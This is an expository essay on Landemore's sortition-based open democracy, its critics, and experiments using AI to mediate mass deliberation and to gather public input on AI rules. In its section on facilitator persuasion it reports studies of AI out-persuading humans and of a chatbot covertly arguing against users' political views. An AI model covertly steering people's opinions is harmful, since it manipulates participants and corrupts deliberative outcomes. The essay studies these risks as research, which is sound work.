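# Hélène Landemore's open democracy and its use in proposals for governing AI

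## Government by citizens chosen by lottery: the model and the objections to it

Open democracy is a model of government in which assemblies of citizens chosen by lottery do much of the work that elected politicians now do. Hélène Landemore, a political science professor at Yale, set out the model in *Open Democracy* (2020) and argued for a more radical version in *Politics Without Politicians* (February 2026). She sat on the committee that governed a French citizens' assembly on end-of-life care, and since 2023 she has proposed ways for the public to take part in governing AI.

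Sortition means choosing people for a public role by lottery. Ancient Athens filled its Council of 500 this way. Modern organizers usually use stratified selection, which adjusts the draw so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. A mini-public is a group that resembles the population in this way and meets to discuss a public question. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public of 50 to a few hundred people who hear evidence, deliberate over several days or months and make recommendations. Deliberation is an exchange of reasons among people who treat one another as equals, which neither a poll nor a vote requires. Legitimacy is a decision's moral standing to bind the people it applies to. Landemore is one of a school of theorists who think legitimacy comes from deliberation as well as from the fair counting of votes.

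### Why elections close off power

Landemore (2017), in *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy*, measured elected government against five criteria from the political scientist Robert Dahl: effective participation, an equal vote at the decisive stage, informed understanding, control of the agenda and the inclusion of all adults. Elections with universal suffrage meet the standards of equal voting and inclusion, but in her view they fail the other three. The system runs whether or not voters understand the issues, and people who vote every few years consent to power without exercising it, since they cannot put an item before the legislature or take part in its discussions.

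Elections also favor people who stand out, who tend to be wealthy, well connected or unusually confident. Landemore does not think campaign finance reform or better civic education would fix this, because she holds that choosing representatives by human judgment always discriminates. A lottery gives everyone in it the same chance of being chosen.

In a 2020 lecture that shares the book's title, *Open Democracy*, Landemore named five institutional principles for a system that does not depend on elections:

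- Participation rights let citizens put proposals before the legislature (a citizens' initiative) or call a referendum on a law they object to (a right of referral).
- Deliberation gives laws and policies their legitimacy.
- Majority rule settles what deliberation leaves in dispute.
- Democratic representation gives citizens equal access to the role of representative, with or without elections.
- Transparency lets everyone else follow what the representatives do.

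Her 2017 list was slightly different. It combined participation and transparency under "openness" and listed rotation separately. Rotation means short terms, from a few months to a few years, that stop a class of professional rulers from forming.

Most of what is new is in the fourth principle. Landemore counts three kinds of representation as democratic alternatives to electoral representation. In lottocratic representation, the representatives are citizens chosen by lottery. In self-selected representation, they are whoever turns up, as at town meetings, Swiss open-air assemblies or online platforms that collect ideas from the public. In liquid representation, a citizen either votes directly on an issue or gives the vote to any other citizen, who may pass it on again. Landemore gives the lottery priority because volunteers are rarely typical of the population. She notes that even in ancient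 Greece, farmers seldom came to the people's assembly.

She combines these elements in what she calls the open mini-public, a body of roughly 150 to 1,000 people. It is "all-purpose", so it can take up any subject, whereas most citizens' assemblies receive a single question from a government. People outside it can send in proposals, challenge its laws and contribute through a permanent online platform. The whole electorate votes on central issues by referendum.

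### The argument from cognitive diversity

A fair method of selection might still produce bad laws. Landemore answers that how well a group solves problems depends heavily on its cognitive diversity, the variety of ways its members see a problem and look for solutions. She relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that under certain conditions a random selection from a large pool of competent problem solvers outperforms a team of the best ones. Solving a problem, in this account, is like searching for the highest point in a foggy landscape, where height stands for the quality of a solution. Each searcher knows a few ways of moving and stops when none of them leads upward. The ablest searchers tend to think alike, so they get stuck on the same hill. In a mixed group, one member can often find a way on from where another has stopped.

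On this account, elected chambers resemble the team of similar experts and share its blind spots. Landemore partly attributes the Yellow Vest movement, the French protests that followed a planned rise in fuel tax, to such blind spots. President Emmanuel Macron later told a citizens' assembly that he would have foreseen the reaction if he had held something like it earlier.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that all the searchers agree on what counts as a better solution. In a 2022 symposium on the book, introduced by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, the philosopher Joshua Cohen objected that this assumption leaves out the conflicts of value that politics has to settle. Nwanevu (2026) similarly argues in *Can We Save Democracy?* that jurors are trying to find out whether someone committed a crime, but a country deciding whether to have a death penalty has no comparable fact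 to discover.

Landemore had anticipated some of this in an earlier book, *Democratic Reason*, where she suggested that many apparent conflicts of value, such as the one between American Democrats and Republicans over the size of government, may rest on disagreements about facts. She also allowed that the mechanism would probably fail in a country as deeply divided as Lebanon. The argument is therefore strongest where people want the same outcome but disagree about how to reach it. Studies that Landemore cites in the symposium find that well-run deliberation persuades people more than it polarizes them, although people can be persuaded of something false.

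### How much of the electoral system would go

Readers of the 2020 book disagreed about whether it meant to replace elected legislatures or supplement them. Cohen asked which Landemore intended, and Mansbridge thought she intended both. Landemore replied that open democracy is, as a theory, an alternative, because elections are optional in it. She preferred to give lawmaking to bodies chosen by lottery, and would accept an elected executive that was clearly subordinate to them. She expected hybrid systems in countries where elections are entrenched. Even there, she wanted to transfer substantial power from elected bodies, because two chambers with rival claims to legitimacy could paralyze each other.

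In *Politics Without Politicians*, Landemore goes further, calling electoral democracy "beyond repair" and saying that her favored system "does away with politicians entirely". Its central institution, a legislature filled by lottery that sets its own agenda, is much the same as before. Referendums, which in 2020 she thought important but not necessarily frequent, become "relatively frequent". The larger change is that she used to argue that open democracy could do without elections and now argues that it should abolish them. Her view of how to get there has changed less. According to Porter, in *Policy by the People*, a 2026 review, she concedes that the idea is partly a provocation and accepts that reform will need the help of politicians.

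### What a random sample guarantees

A group can represent a population only if it is large enough to contain the population's variety. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, 20 people chosen at random have about a 36% chance of including none of its members (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). With 150 people, the chance falls to about 0.05%. An assembly of 150 would have seven or eight members from this minority on average, though about one in eighteen such assemblies would have three or fewer.

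These figures assume that everyone invited accepts, but most people refuse. The political scientist Christopher Achen reports in the symposium that 80% of those drawn in Iceland declined, as did well over 90% in Canada and the Netherlands. The refusals matter because they are not random. Achen found that well-educated people held more than twice their proportionate share of seats in the assemblies of British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands. If members of the 5% minority accept half as often as everyone else, they make up about 2.6% of those willing to serve, and the chance that an assembly of 150 includes none of them rises to about 2%, more than forty times the original figure.

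Stratified selection corrects the imbalance only on the traits that organizers measure. People with little schooling who accept an invitation may still be more interested in politics, or trust the government more, than those who decline. Landemore replies that pay and childcare bring in people who would otherwise refuse, that some reformers would make service compulsory, like jury duty, and that elected chambers are far less representative. The comparison with parliaments is fair, but elected members can also point to the votes they won, while members chosen by lottery have little to rely on except their resemblance to the public. Gaps in that resemblance are therefore more damaging to an assembly chosen by lottery than to a parliament.

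### Iceland, Ireland and France

Public processes of this kind can be compared by who takes part, whether participants reason together, who sets the agenda, and whether anyone must act on the result.

Iceland began to rewrite its constitution in 2010, after the financial crisis. As Buge (2020) explains in *À la recherche d’une représentation démocratique*, the process combined a lottery, an election, public participation and a referendum. A forum of about 950 people, mostly chosen by lottery, discussed the values that the constitution should express. An elected council of 25 citizens then wrote the text and invited comments online. About two-thirds of those who voted in an advisory referendum in 2012 supported using the draft as the basis for a new constitution, but parliament never passed it. Landemore blames the failure on the electoral parts of the process, the parties and parliament.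 But the drafters were elected too, so Iceland is better evidence for opening constitution-writing to the public than for giving the job to people chosen by lottery.

Ireland's parliament referred the question of abortion to an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge. The assembly recommended liberalizing the law, and in 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Achen doubts that the assembly deserves the credit. Polls already showed a majority for change, and he argues that politicians used the assembly to avoid blame for defying the Catholic Church. Landemore answers that if politicians could not act without the assembly, it was necessary. Both accounts can be true. The assembly seems to have enabled a decision that most voters already wanted, which is useful but different from working out a policy that the country had not yet considered.

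France's Citizens' Convention for Climate came closest to the model. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people worked on how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions fairly and produced 149 proposals. The government chose the topic, but Macron promised that the results would go "without filter" to a parliamentary vote or a referendum, or be put into effect by regulation. The members therefore had something close to a power of initiative, though not the final decision.

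Accounts of what the government did with the proposals differ widely. Landemore wrote in 2022 that at least 25% had become law. Porter says that almost all did. In *Politics Without Politicians*, a mid-2026 interview with Landemore, Chwalisz mentions a later study which found that the vast majority had entered legislation in some form. The most likely explanation is that some people count only proposals enacted more or less whole, while others include diluted versions. Porter says the members were extremely dissatisfied and felt that politicians had taken control away from them.

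The members had also decided against asking for a referendum on their proposals because they expected to lose it. But Landemore says polls showed that majorities of the public backed 13 of the 14 main proposals, all but a lower speed limit on highways.

The record beyond these cases is disputed. Achen counted some 50 other proposals from the Irish assemblies, together with those from Iceland and three Canadian provinces, and found that none had become law. Landemore points to a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental research body, in which public authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in 81% of cases. That figure covers only the 55 cases with data, out of several hundred, and accepting a recommendation is easier than enacting it.

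### Deference and accountability

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such assemblies power even if they work well. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) calls deference politically blind when people have no reason to expect that someone else's decisions will match those they would have made with the relevant information, as when a voter picks a candidate by tossing a coin. She argues that citizens outside an assembly are in the same position. A representative sample of a divided country includes some people who share a given citizen's values and others who oppose them, and that citizen cannot tell in advance which side will win. This applies more clearly the more faithfully an assembly mirrors the public.

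Lafont argues that the problem would remain even if the assembly were likely to be right, because a citizen who does not know the reasons for a decision can obey it but cannot adopt it as her own view. If she is told that gene editing of embryos is acceptable, she does not know whether the reason is that the risks are small or that the benefits outweigh them, and each reason would commit her to different views on other questions.

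Landemore's main safeguard is the referendum. In the symposium she wrote that votes of the whole electorate are necessary for the system's legitimacy and that citizens should be able to start them by collecting signatures, but she was unsure how often they should happen. Laws that never reach a referendum remain open to Lafont's charge. Lafont does concede, in a point that could help Landemore, that deferring to a majority is not blind when a citizen has grounds to think that majority decisions will usually go her way. The Irish vote and the French polls suggest that assemblies can track majority opinion fairly closely, which gives some such grounds to people who are usually in the majority, but none to people in a lasting minority.

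The second objection is that members chosen by lottery are not accountable to the public. Lafont and Urbinati, in *Why Citizens' Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, point out that these members have no mandate to pursue one policy over another and, unlike elected officials, can't lose their seats for ignoring the public. Landemore has compared them to jurors, whom democracies trust even though voters can't remove them. She also relies on members having to defend their positions to one another, which the legal scholar Ethan Leib calls discursive accountability. Leib thinks this is too little. He notes that courts instruct and supervise juries, and he would have assembly members swear an oath to serve the public. In the French climate convention, 35% of members said that they spoke only for themselves. Landemore welcomed Leib's suggestions. In her own design, the strongest outside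 check is the right of referral, which lets citizens stop a bad law by forcing a vote on it but puts no pressure on the individuals who wrote it.

Under Lafont and Urbinati's plan, civil society groups would gather signatures for proposals, several assemblies would review, improve and rank them, and then parliaments or voters would decide. Landemore's participation rights would allow much of this too. The difference is that she would also let an assembly make law itself.

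### Who runs the assembly

Members chosen by lottery arrive with little experience and depend on others for their timetable, their information and often their wording. In her 2020 book, Landemore discussed the risk that officials and interest groups could capture an assembly, and she has since come to worry about organizers as well. She told Chwalisz that purely advisory assemblies are easily captured and can give an illusion of power. During the end-of-life assembly, she came to doubt that her committee should decide matters such as which members would speak to Macron. A former member of that assembly later wrote that participants had so little control that they never learned to govern themselves. When they had the choice, they let the facilitators write the report because they did not trust one another to do it.

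Her remedy is to hand control to the assembly's members. In a Connecticut citizens' assembly on property taxes, a governance committee of 17, including Landemore, was to give up its voting rights on July 11, 2026, and let the members choose the experts, schedule and format. This answers the complaint about organizers more fully than earlier assemblies did, but it does not give members control of the whole agenda, since the topic and certain guardrails were in place before they took over. It may also make experts harder to resist, because people new to a subject are poorly placed to judge who should teach them about it.

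### The reviews of *Politics Without Politicians*

Nwanevu mainly objects that abolishing elections would take a small but certain power from every citizen and offer in return a remote chance of a large one. The United States has about 270 million adults. If a national assembly of 500 replaced all its members every year, the average adult would have about one chance in 9,000 of serving over 60 years. Landemore answers in the book that the odds improve in state and local assemblies. Nwanevu rejects this answer because a say on a local bike lane is no substitute for a say on going to war. He seems right about service in an assembly. Frequent referendums would return some power to everyone else, though he finds the book unclear about what authority they would have.

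He also sees a contradiction in the route to reform. If voters can elect politicians selfless enough to abolish their own jobs, they could presumably elect politicians good enough to govern. Citizens may be able to avoid part of this problem by making the change themselves. In Michigan, a citizens' movement amended the state constitution so that a commission of 13 ordinary voters (four Republicans, four Democrats and five independents) draws the electoral districts. Citizens can do this only where they already have the right to propose constitutional changes.

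Porter is more sympathetic, but he doubts that removing politicians would remove leaders. His evidence comes from Landemore's own account of the climate convention. One member, whom she calls Omar, shouted at experts and struck her as unpleasant, but the group liked and respected him. Porter sees him as an emerging political leader, and expects that tired or shy members would let such people represent them and eventually want to vote for them. Professional facilitators and small-group discussions, which Landemore describes at length, give quieter members more room to speak. Rotation would also end each member's term, though a popular former member could keep a following outside the assembly.

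Porter also asks for an example of an assembly that clearly had the final say on a pressing national issue. Landemore cites the Michigan commission as proof that ordinary citizens can make binding decisions, and its members did enact the state's new maps in 2021. But the lottery selected them from people who had applied, and their only task was to draw maps for one state.

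## Using AI to bring millions of people into deliberation

A citizens' assembly leaves out almost everyone. Landemore addresses this problem in *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, which she drafted in 2022 and published as a book chapter in 2024. Her theory of legitimacy calls for deliberation that includes everyone, but deliberation stops working somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people, so beyond that size a small group has to deliberate for the rest. Lafont objects to leaving deliberation to that group. Landemore asks whether software could let far more people take part.

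The difficulty goes back to a dispute between Joshua Cohen and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In 1989 Cohen described democracy as an association whose members settle the terms of their common life by reasoning together in public, without mentioning representatives. Habermas thought that a whole society neither could nor should work this way. He divided public life into two tracks. In the formal track, parliaments, courts and agencies deliberate under rules and make decisions. In the informal track, people talk freely in associations, cafés and the press, and the media and political parties carry some of their ideas to the decision-makers. Landemore objects that unregulated talk tends to reproduce existing inequalities of power, so there is little reason to trust the agenda it produces. She wants a third track between the two, where large numbers of people deliberate in an organized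 way about what the decision-makers should take up.

### The Great National Debate

France tried something like this in early 2019, with very little technology. President Macron answered the Yellow Vest protests with a two-month national consultation on taxation, public services, the ecological transition and democracy. About 500,000 people attended some 10,000 local meetings, and between 500,000 and 1.5 million contributed online. Residents of more than 16,000 municipalities filled 18,847 grievance books. About 1,400 people, chosen by lottery, attended 21 assemblies. Landemore conservatively estimates that 1.5% of France's 67 million people took part.

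Most participants were self-selected. Retired people, men and Macron sympathizers were overrepresented at the local meetings, while the working-class people from the edges of towns who had started the protests were largely missing. The meetings had no trained facilitators, and their chairs had usually appointed themselves. On the government's website, people could post their views but could not reply to one another. Landemore thinks the best deliberation took place in the assemblies filled by lottery, but only about one participant in 700 sat in one.

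It was also hard to draw conclusions from the results. Five companies sorted the material with text analysis and visual maps of agreement, but nobody had decided in advance how much weight to give website comments relative to the assemblies' conclusions. The organizers tried to connect the two levels by opening the regional assemblies with an hour-long slide presentation of the provisional national results, but it is unclear whether this influenced anyone. The debate led to some policy changes and to the climate convention, but Landemore does not think the debate qualifies as mass deliberation.

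### One online room for everyone

Cyril Velikanov, a retired Russian engineer, has proposed bringing thousands or even hundreds of thousands of volunteers into a single online discussion, in a process he calls Mass Online Deliberation. Participants post proposals and comment on them. An algorithm groups similar contributions so that each person sees a map of the whole discussion instead of a long list of posts. It also randomly chooses participants to moderate, edit and evaluate the posts. Everyone then receives the combined results, and the discussion moves to its next stage. The process ends in a decision.

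Landemore would give most of these chores to AI and have people only judge the proposals. She and her colleagues had tested the evaluation step in Finland, where the public helped revise a law on off-road traffic, but the other steps were untested when she wrote. She doubts that the process would produce much deliberation. In a crowd of that size, each person has little influence and little reason to make an effort, so many would scroll through the comments and few would argue. People from vulnerable groups might not defend an unpopular view in such a crowd. The participants would also be volunteers, which was the main weakness of the Great National Debate. She grants that self-selected crowds can still do good work, as Wikipedia does, but does not want them to replace a random sample.

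### Many assemblies that keep changing members

The other design increases the number of regional assemblies. Organizers would randomly divide the whole population into assemblies of 100 or 500 people, which would all discuss the same question. They would then reshuffle everyone into new assemblies and repeat this until each person had talked with every other.

Full rotation, in which everyone eventually meets everyone else, is impossible. In a group of 100, a person meets 99 others, so meeting all 67 million people in France would take each person at least 677,000 rounds. If each round lasted a day and a half, like the regional assemblies of 2019, the process would take about 2,800 years, even if no two people ever met twice. With random reshuffling, repeat meetings would stretch it to roughly 50,000 years for the average person. Assemblies of 500 would shorten the 2,800 years to about 550,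 but nobody can talk with 499 people in a day and a half.

Landemore accepts that complete rotation would take too long and would mostly repeat the same conversations, so she looks for a point to stop. She starts from referendums, which people usually accept if at least half of the electorate turns out. She thinks the minimum can be lower for deliberation, because it demands more effort than voting and because a lottery avoids the bias of a low turnout. She sees a case for 10 to 15% of the population, though she calls the figure somewhat arbitrary.

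In France, 10% would mean 6.7 million people in 67,000 assemblies of 100. A properly drawn sample of a few thousand already resembles the population closely, so representativeness requires far fewer people. Landemore also suggests continuing until the assemblies have covered a wide enough range of views. That could take more than a few thousand people, but probably still far fewer than 10% of the population. If only one person in 100,000 holds a certain view, a random draw of 300,000 people, less than half a percent of the population, would have a 95% chance of including at least one person who holds it.

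The better argument for including so many people is that most would get a turn. If organizers drew a new random 10% of the population each year to discuss one major question, about 88% would take part at least once in 20 years. That would partly answer Nwanevu's complaint that a lottery offers citizens only a remote chance of power, although each participant would have very little influence.

Refusals are a more serious problem. At the refusal rates that Achen reported for Canada and the Netherlands, organizers could invite every person in France and still not fill 6.7 million places. The lottery would then have no effect on who took part, and the participants would again be volunteers. The design therefore depends on compulsory service, which Landemore would prefer, or very strong incentives.

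### Whether a second assembly would agree with the first

Landemore's case for assemblies chosen by lottery rests on the idea that they show what the whole public would think if it had the chance to deliberate. The French sociologist Dominique Schnapper denies this, arguing that even the same people would reach a different result a second time if, for example, the first speaker turned the conversation in another direction.

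There is little evidence on whether separate assemblies would reach the same conclusions, because organizers almost never run the same assembly twice. The closest case Landemore found is the Great National Debate, where 12 of 18 assemblies separately proposed some new form of democratic governance to manage the green transition. According to one of the organizers, this helped persuade Macron to call the climate convention. The proposals were not fully independent, since the assemblies had heard a presentation of the same national results, and the idea they shared was very general. On the other hand, each assembly came from a different region, which should have made agreement less likely. The result suggests that assemblies may converge on a broad direction, but it doesn't show whether they would agree on the details of a law.

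### The work for AI

In her paper, Landemore assigns AI four tasks that people already perform in assemblies. An AI facilitator would run group discussions, sharing out speaking time and keeping the conversation going. Other tools would translate between participants, check facts as they come up and sort thousands of arguments into a manageable number. The main argument for automation is cost. With one human facilitator for every ten people, 6.7 million participants would need 670,000 facilitators. For a 2009 event in Brussels, organizers had to hire interpreters for more than 20 languages.

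She adds some tasks that people could not do at this scale. Software could compare conversations across all the assemblies and detect when new ideas had stopped appearing, so the organizers would know when to end the rotation. It could measure the quality of the discussion and call in a human supervisor if the quality dropped. It could also pass promising ideas between groups, so that a good proposal made late in one assembly would not be lost.

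The last of these tasks is the riskiest. One way to find promising ideas is to ask a random group of participants to rate them. Another is to let the software pick whatever spreads fastest, but Landemore recognizes that this could be hostility to immigrants or minorities. As safeguards, she proposes an ethics committee to review potentially problematic ideas before they spread further, and a way for participants to report rule violations. The committee would have considerable power over what millions of people discussed, but she does not say who would appoint it. Carrying ideas between groups would also weaken her reply to Schnapper, because agreement among assemblies is good evidence only if they reached it separately. Landemore partly concedes this when she says it may be better to keep the groups independent up to a point.

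### Pol.is and the Stanford moderator

Taiwan has the best-known system for consulting large numbers of people online. After the Sunflower protests of 2014, the government began using pol.is, a platform where people write short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups participants by their votes and shows which statements win support across the groups. Officials have used the results on issues such as how to regulate Uber. In *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (2023), an essay in the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, Landemore wrote that this kind of consultation engaged 12 million people, nearly half the population.

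Voting on statements is a good way to find agreement, but it involves little exchange of reasons. In 2023 pol.is began to add a language model that represents each opinion group, so users can question the other side. Landemore thought this made the platform more deliberative. But the user is talking to a model's account of other people, which she distinguishes in the same essay from deep deliberation among humans.

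Stanford University's platform uses an automated moderator to run video discussions in small groups. The moderator times speakers, passes the turn and helps the group decide when to change topic. Meta used the platform for an event with 6,000 people in 2022. A year later Landemore wrote that there was no evidence that AI facilitators did better than humans. A 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues found that participants rated discussions with the automated moderator about as highly as those with human moderators, on points such as whether the group had considered opposing arguments. Equal quality at a much lower price would be enough for Landemore's purposes. However, the ratings reflect only the participants' impressions, and managing a queue of speakers is the simplest part of a facilitator's job.

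### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities have run the largest experiments on AI mediation. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe a system that they named the Habermas Machine. It works in four steps:

1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
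2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and the system picks the winners of this simulated election.
3. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves, then privately criticize the winner.
4. The system writes new drafts that take account of the criticisms. The participants rank these and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

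The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one of them, 75 groups compared the system's statements with statements by a human mediator and preferred the system's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result does not show that the system would beat a professional. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

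Tessler and colleagues also measured whether the groups became less divided. They subtracted the share of members on the smaller side of a question from the share on the larger side, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. After mediation, the average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average effect was equivalent to one switch in every five groups. The score did not change among people who only read and rated one another's opinions. The effect may come more from the procedure than from the AI, since the researchers saw similar movement in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

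The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. However, opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

The researchers then held a virtual assembly for 200 people selected to match the UK population. In three weekly one-hour sessions, small groups discussed the same nine questions. The assembly also partly tested Schnapper's objection, because many groups from the same population considered the same issues separately. On five of the nine questions, participants tended to move in the same direction. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. The evidence was weaker for three others,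 and views on Brexit did not move. These results are some evidence of a common direction, but they come from an exploratory analysis of average opinion, and the same system wrote the statements for every group.

It is debatable whether this is deliberation, because the participants never spoke to one another and had no experts or evidence to consider. In her 2022 draft, Landemore had already set aside DeepMind's early work on building consensus from written opinions because it lacked the exchange that is supposed to give laws their legitimacy. The round of criticism partly meets her objection, but people respond to a text about the group's views, not to one another.

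In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues, several of whom developed the system, are cautious about using it with larger groups. They had tested it only on groups of up to five. A statement meant to satisfy thousands might be too bland to be useful, and it would be hard to check a summary of 1,000 opinions for ones the model had made up. They suggest working in layers. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table, then combine the statements ten at a time until one was left. People could inspect every layer. The same method would need seven layers for 6.7 million people, and a minority's point could be lost at any of them. The researchers also warn that the system relies on people being honest, and that in a real dispute they could learn to exaggerate their views to pull the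 statement toward them.

### Objections to AI mediation

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali think AI should stay out of formal democratic decisions. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), they argue that people who lose a majority vote can see how they lost, which gives them a reason to accept the result. People who lose because a language model wrote one consensus statement rather than another cannot inspect or repeat the process. The Habermas Machine partly avoids this problem because its participants vote on the drafts. But they can only choose among the drafts they see, and the developers did nothing to diversify these beyond removing exact duplicates. The objection is therefore much stronger against letting such a system settle a question than against using it to draft proposals that people can amend or reject.

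Lazar and Manuali also doubt that the experiments would carry over to real politics. The participants had little at stake and no party or interest group pressing them, so almost any method of discussion would look good. They add that people's unwillingness to spend time on deliberation holds it back more than any shortage of facilitators. This seems right for ordinary assemblies, given how many people refuse to join them. Landemore's plan would have too few willing participants and too few facilitators. Cheaper facilitation would solve only the second problem, and moving online might make the first worse if, as they suspect, people are readier to compromise when they meet in person. Lazar and Manuali would rather use AI in informal public debate, for example to moderate content or to help people find and understand information.

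DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, judges these tools by their effect on the people who use them. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026), Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues argue that assemblies are valuable partly because they train citizens to listen, reason and tolerate conflict. They ask whether people would keep an ability if the tool were taken away. By this standard, translation and transcription do little harm, and an AI-written first summary can be worth using if participants then question and revise it. But a system that works out the common ground for people deprives them of practice in finding it themselves, and the institute finds it hard to call the Habermas Machine deliberation at all. It also criticizes AI moderators that enforce equal speaking times regardless of how the discussion is going.

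As an alternative, Chwalisz and colleagues describe a Japanese tool called Cartographer. After an expert speaks, the tool prompts each participant to write what they think and what they still do not understand, and the people at the table look at the answers together before they start talking. In a randomized trial reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested a chat assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages in divisive political conversations. Users could ignore its suggestions. The assistant improved the other person's view of the conversation and made both people more willing to let opponents express their views, but it did not change their opinions on policy. Neither tool replaces the conversation. DemocracyNext's argument is still largely a hypothesis, because few researchers have measured whether people deliberate better or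 worse after using such tools.

Landemore now emphasizes personal contact more than she did in the 2022 paper. DemocracyNext quotes her as saying in 2026 that an assembly gains its collective intelligence only "if you trigger the love part first". This view is hard to reconcile with any design in which people mainly exchange text with a machine.

### Persuasion by the facilitator

An AI facilitator could also change people's minds when it is only supposed to help them talk. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Covert influence seems to be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against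 users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, users' opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

The second study is reassuring about a slight slant in a tool that people use for many purposes, but less so about assemblies, where participants would spend hours with the same system on one political question and might rely on it for facts. A system that explains the issue, checks claims and writes the summary has more chances to persuade people than one that only keeps time. Tessler and colleagues looked for such influence and found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts in opinion, though their assembly was small enough that they could have missed a modest effect.

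Facilitator bias becomes a bigger problem when a single model runs thousands of assemblies, because it would bring the same bias to all of them. Human facilitators have different biases, which partly cancel out. Assemblies run by one model might agree with one another because they had the same facilitator, and the organizers could mistake this agreement for the considered view of the public. To check, they would need to run some assemblies with other models and some with human facilitators, and compare the results.

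## What happened when companies and governments asked the public about AI

AI companies have used some of these methods to ask the public how AI should behave. By 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each commissioned a project based on deliberative democracy (Malkin and Alnemr, *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, 2024). Belgium had also held a citizens' assembly on AI by then. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Belgian government differed in how they chose participants and whether the participants talked to one another, but all four set the subject and kept the right to ignore the answers.

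### OpenAI's grants

In May 2023 the nonprofit arm of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), each team had about three months to build a prototype, try it on at least 500 people and publish the results. OpenAI supplied eight questions, such as when an assistant may give medical advice or offer emotional support, and teams could add their own. The grants covered only how models should behave, although OpenAI acknowledged that the public could also help decide matters such as how to share AI's economic benefits. OpenAI told applicants that better methods mattered more than the answers, which would not be binding.

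OpenAI's grant program received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten teams. Landemore advised the program. The teams' methods varied so much that there is no single result. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes one team that let participants spread voting tokens across statements to show how strongly they felt. Another, called Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines on how an assistant should handle subjects such as vaccines. Every guideline from its American sessions had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But a few people in each session thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions.

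Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. This somewhat supports Schnapper's doubt that a second assembly would agree with the first, though OpenAI gives no figures and does not separate quick opinions from those formed after deliberation. Some teams also found that people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, and most had serious difficulty reaching people with poor access to technology. In the Philippines, speech recognition software performed poorly in Tagalog and other local languages.

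In January 2024, OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build a system for feeding public input into its models. In an August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore wrote that the program fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

Anthropic trains its model Claude using a constitution, which is a written set of principles for judging the model's behavior. Anthropic employees wrote the early versions. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked members of the public to write an alternative, then trained a model on it.

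A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. To qualify, they had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The organizers added this test because pilot participants had been confused and submitted irrelevant statements. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, assumed that the test would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest than recently reading and talking about generative AI, so the sample probably left out many of the people who pay little attention to AI.

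Participants used a version of pol.is, the platform used in Taiwan. They voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The organizers provided 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

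The software found two opinion groups among the voters. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, so a large group could not simply outvote a small one. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.765. If everyone in one group agreed but only 60% of the other, it scored 0.6, even though most participants supported it.

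Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. This put the cutoff at 0.723, a figure nobody had chosen as the right level of agreement. The researchers merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

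During training, a model compared two answers to a prompt and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The final model learned from many such choices which answers to prefer. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

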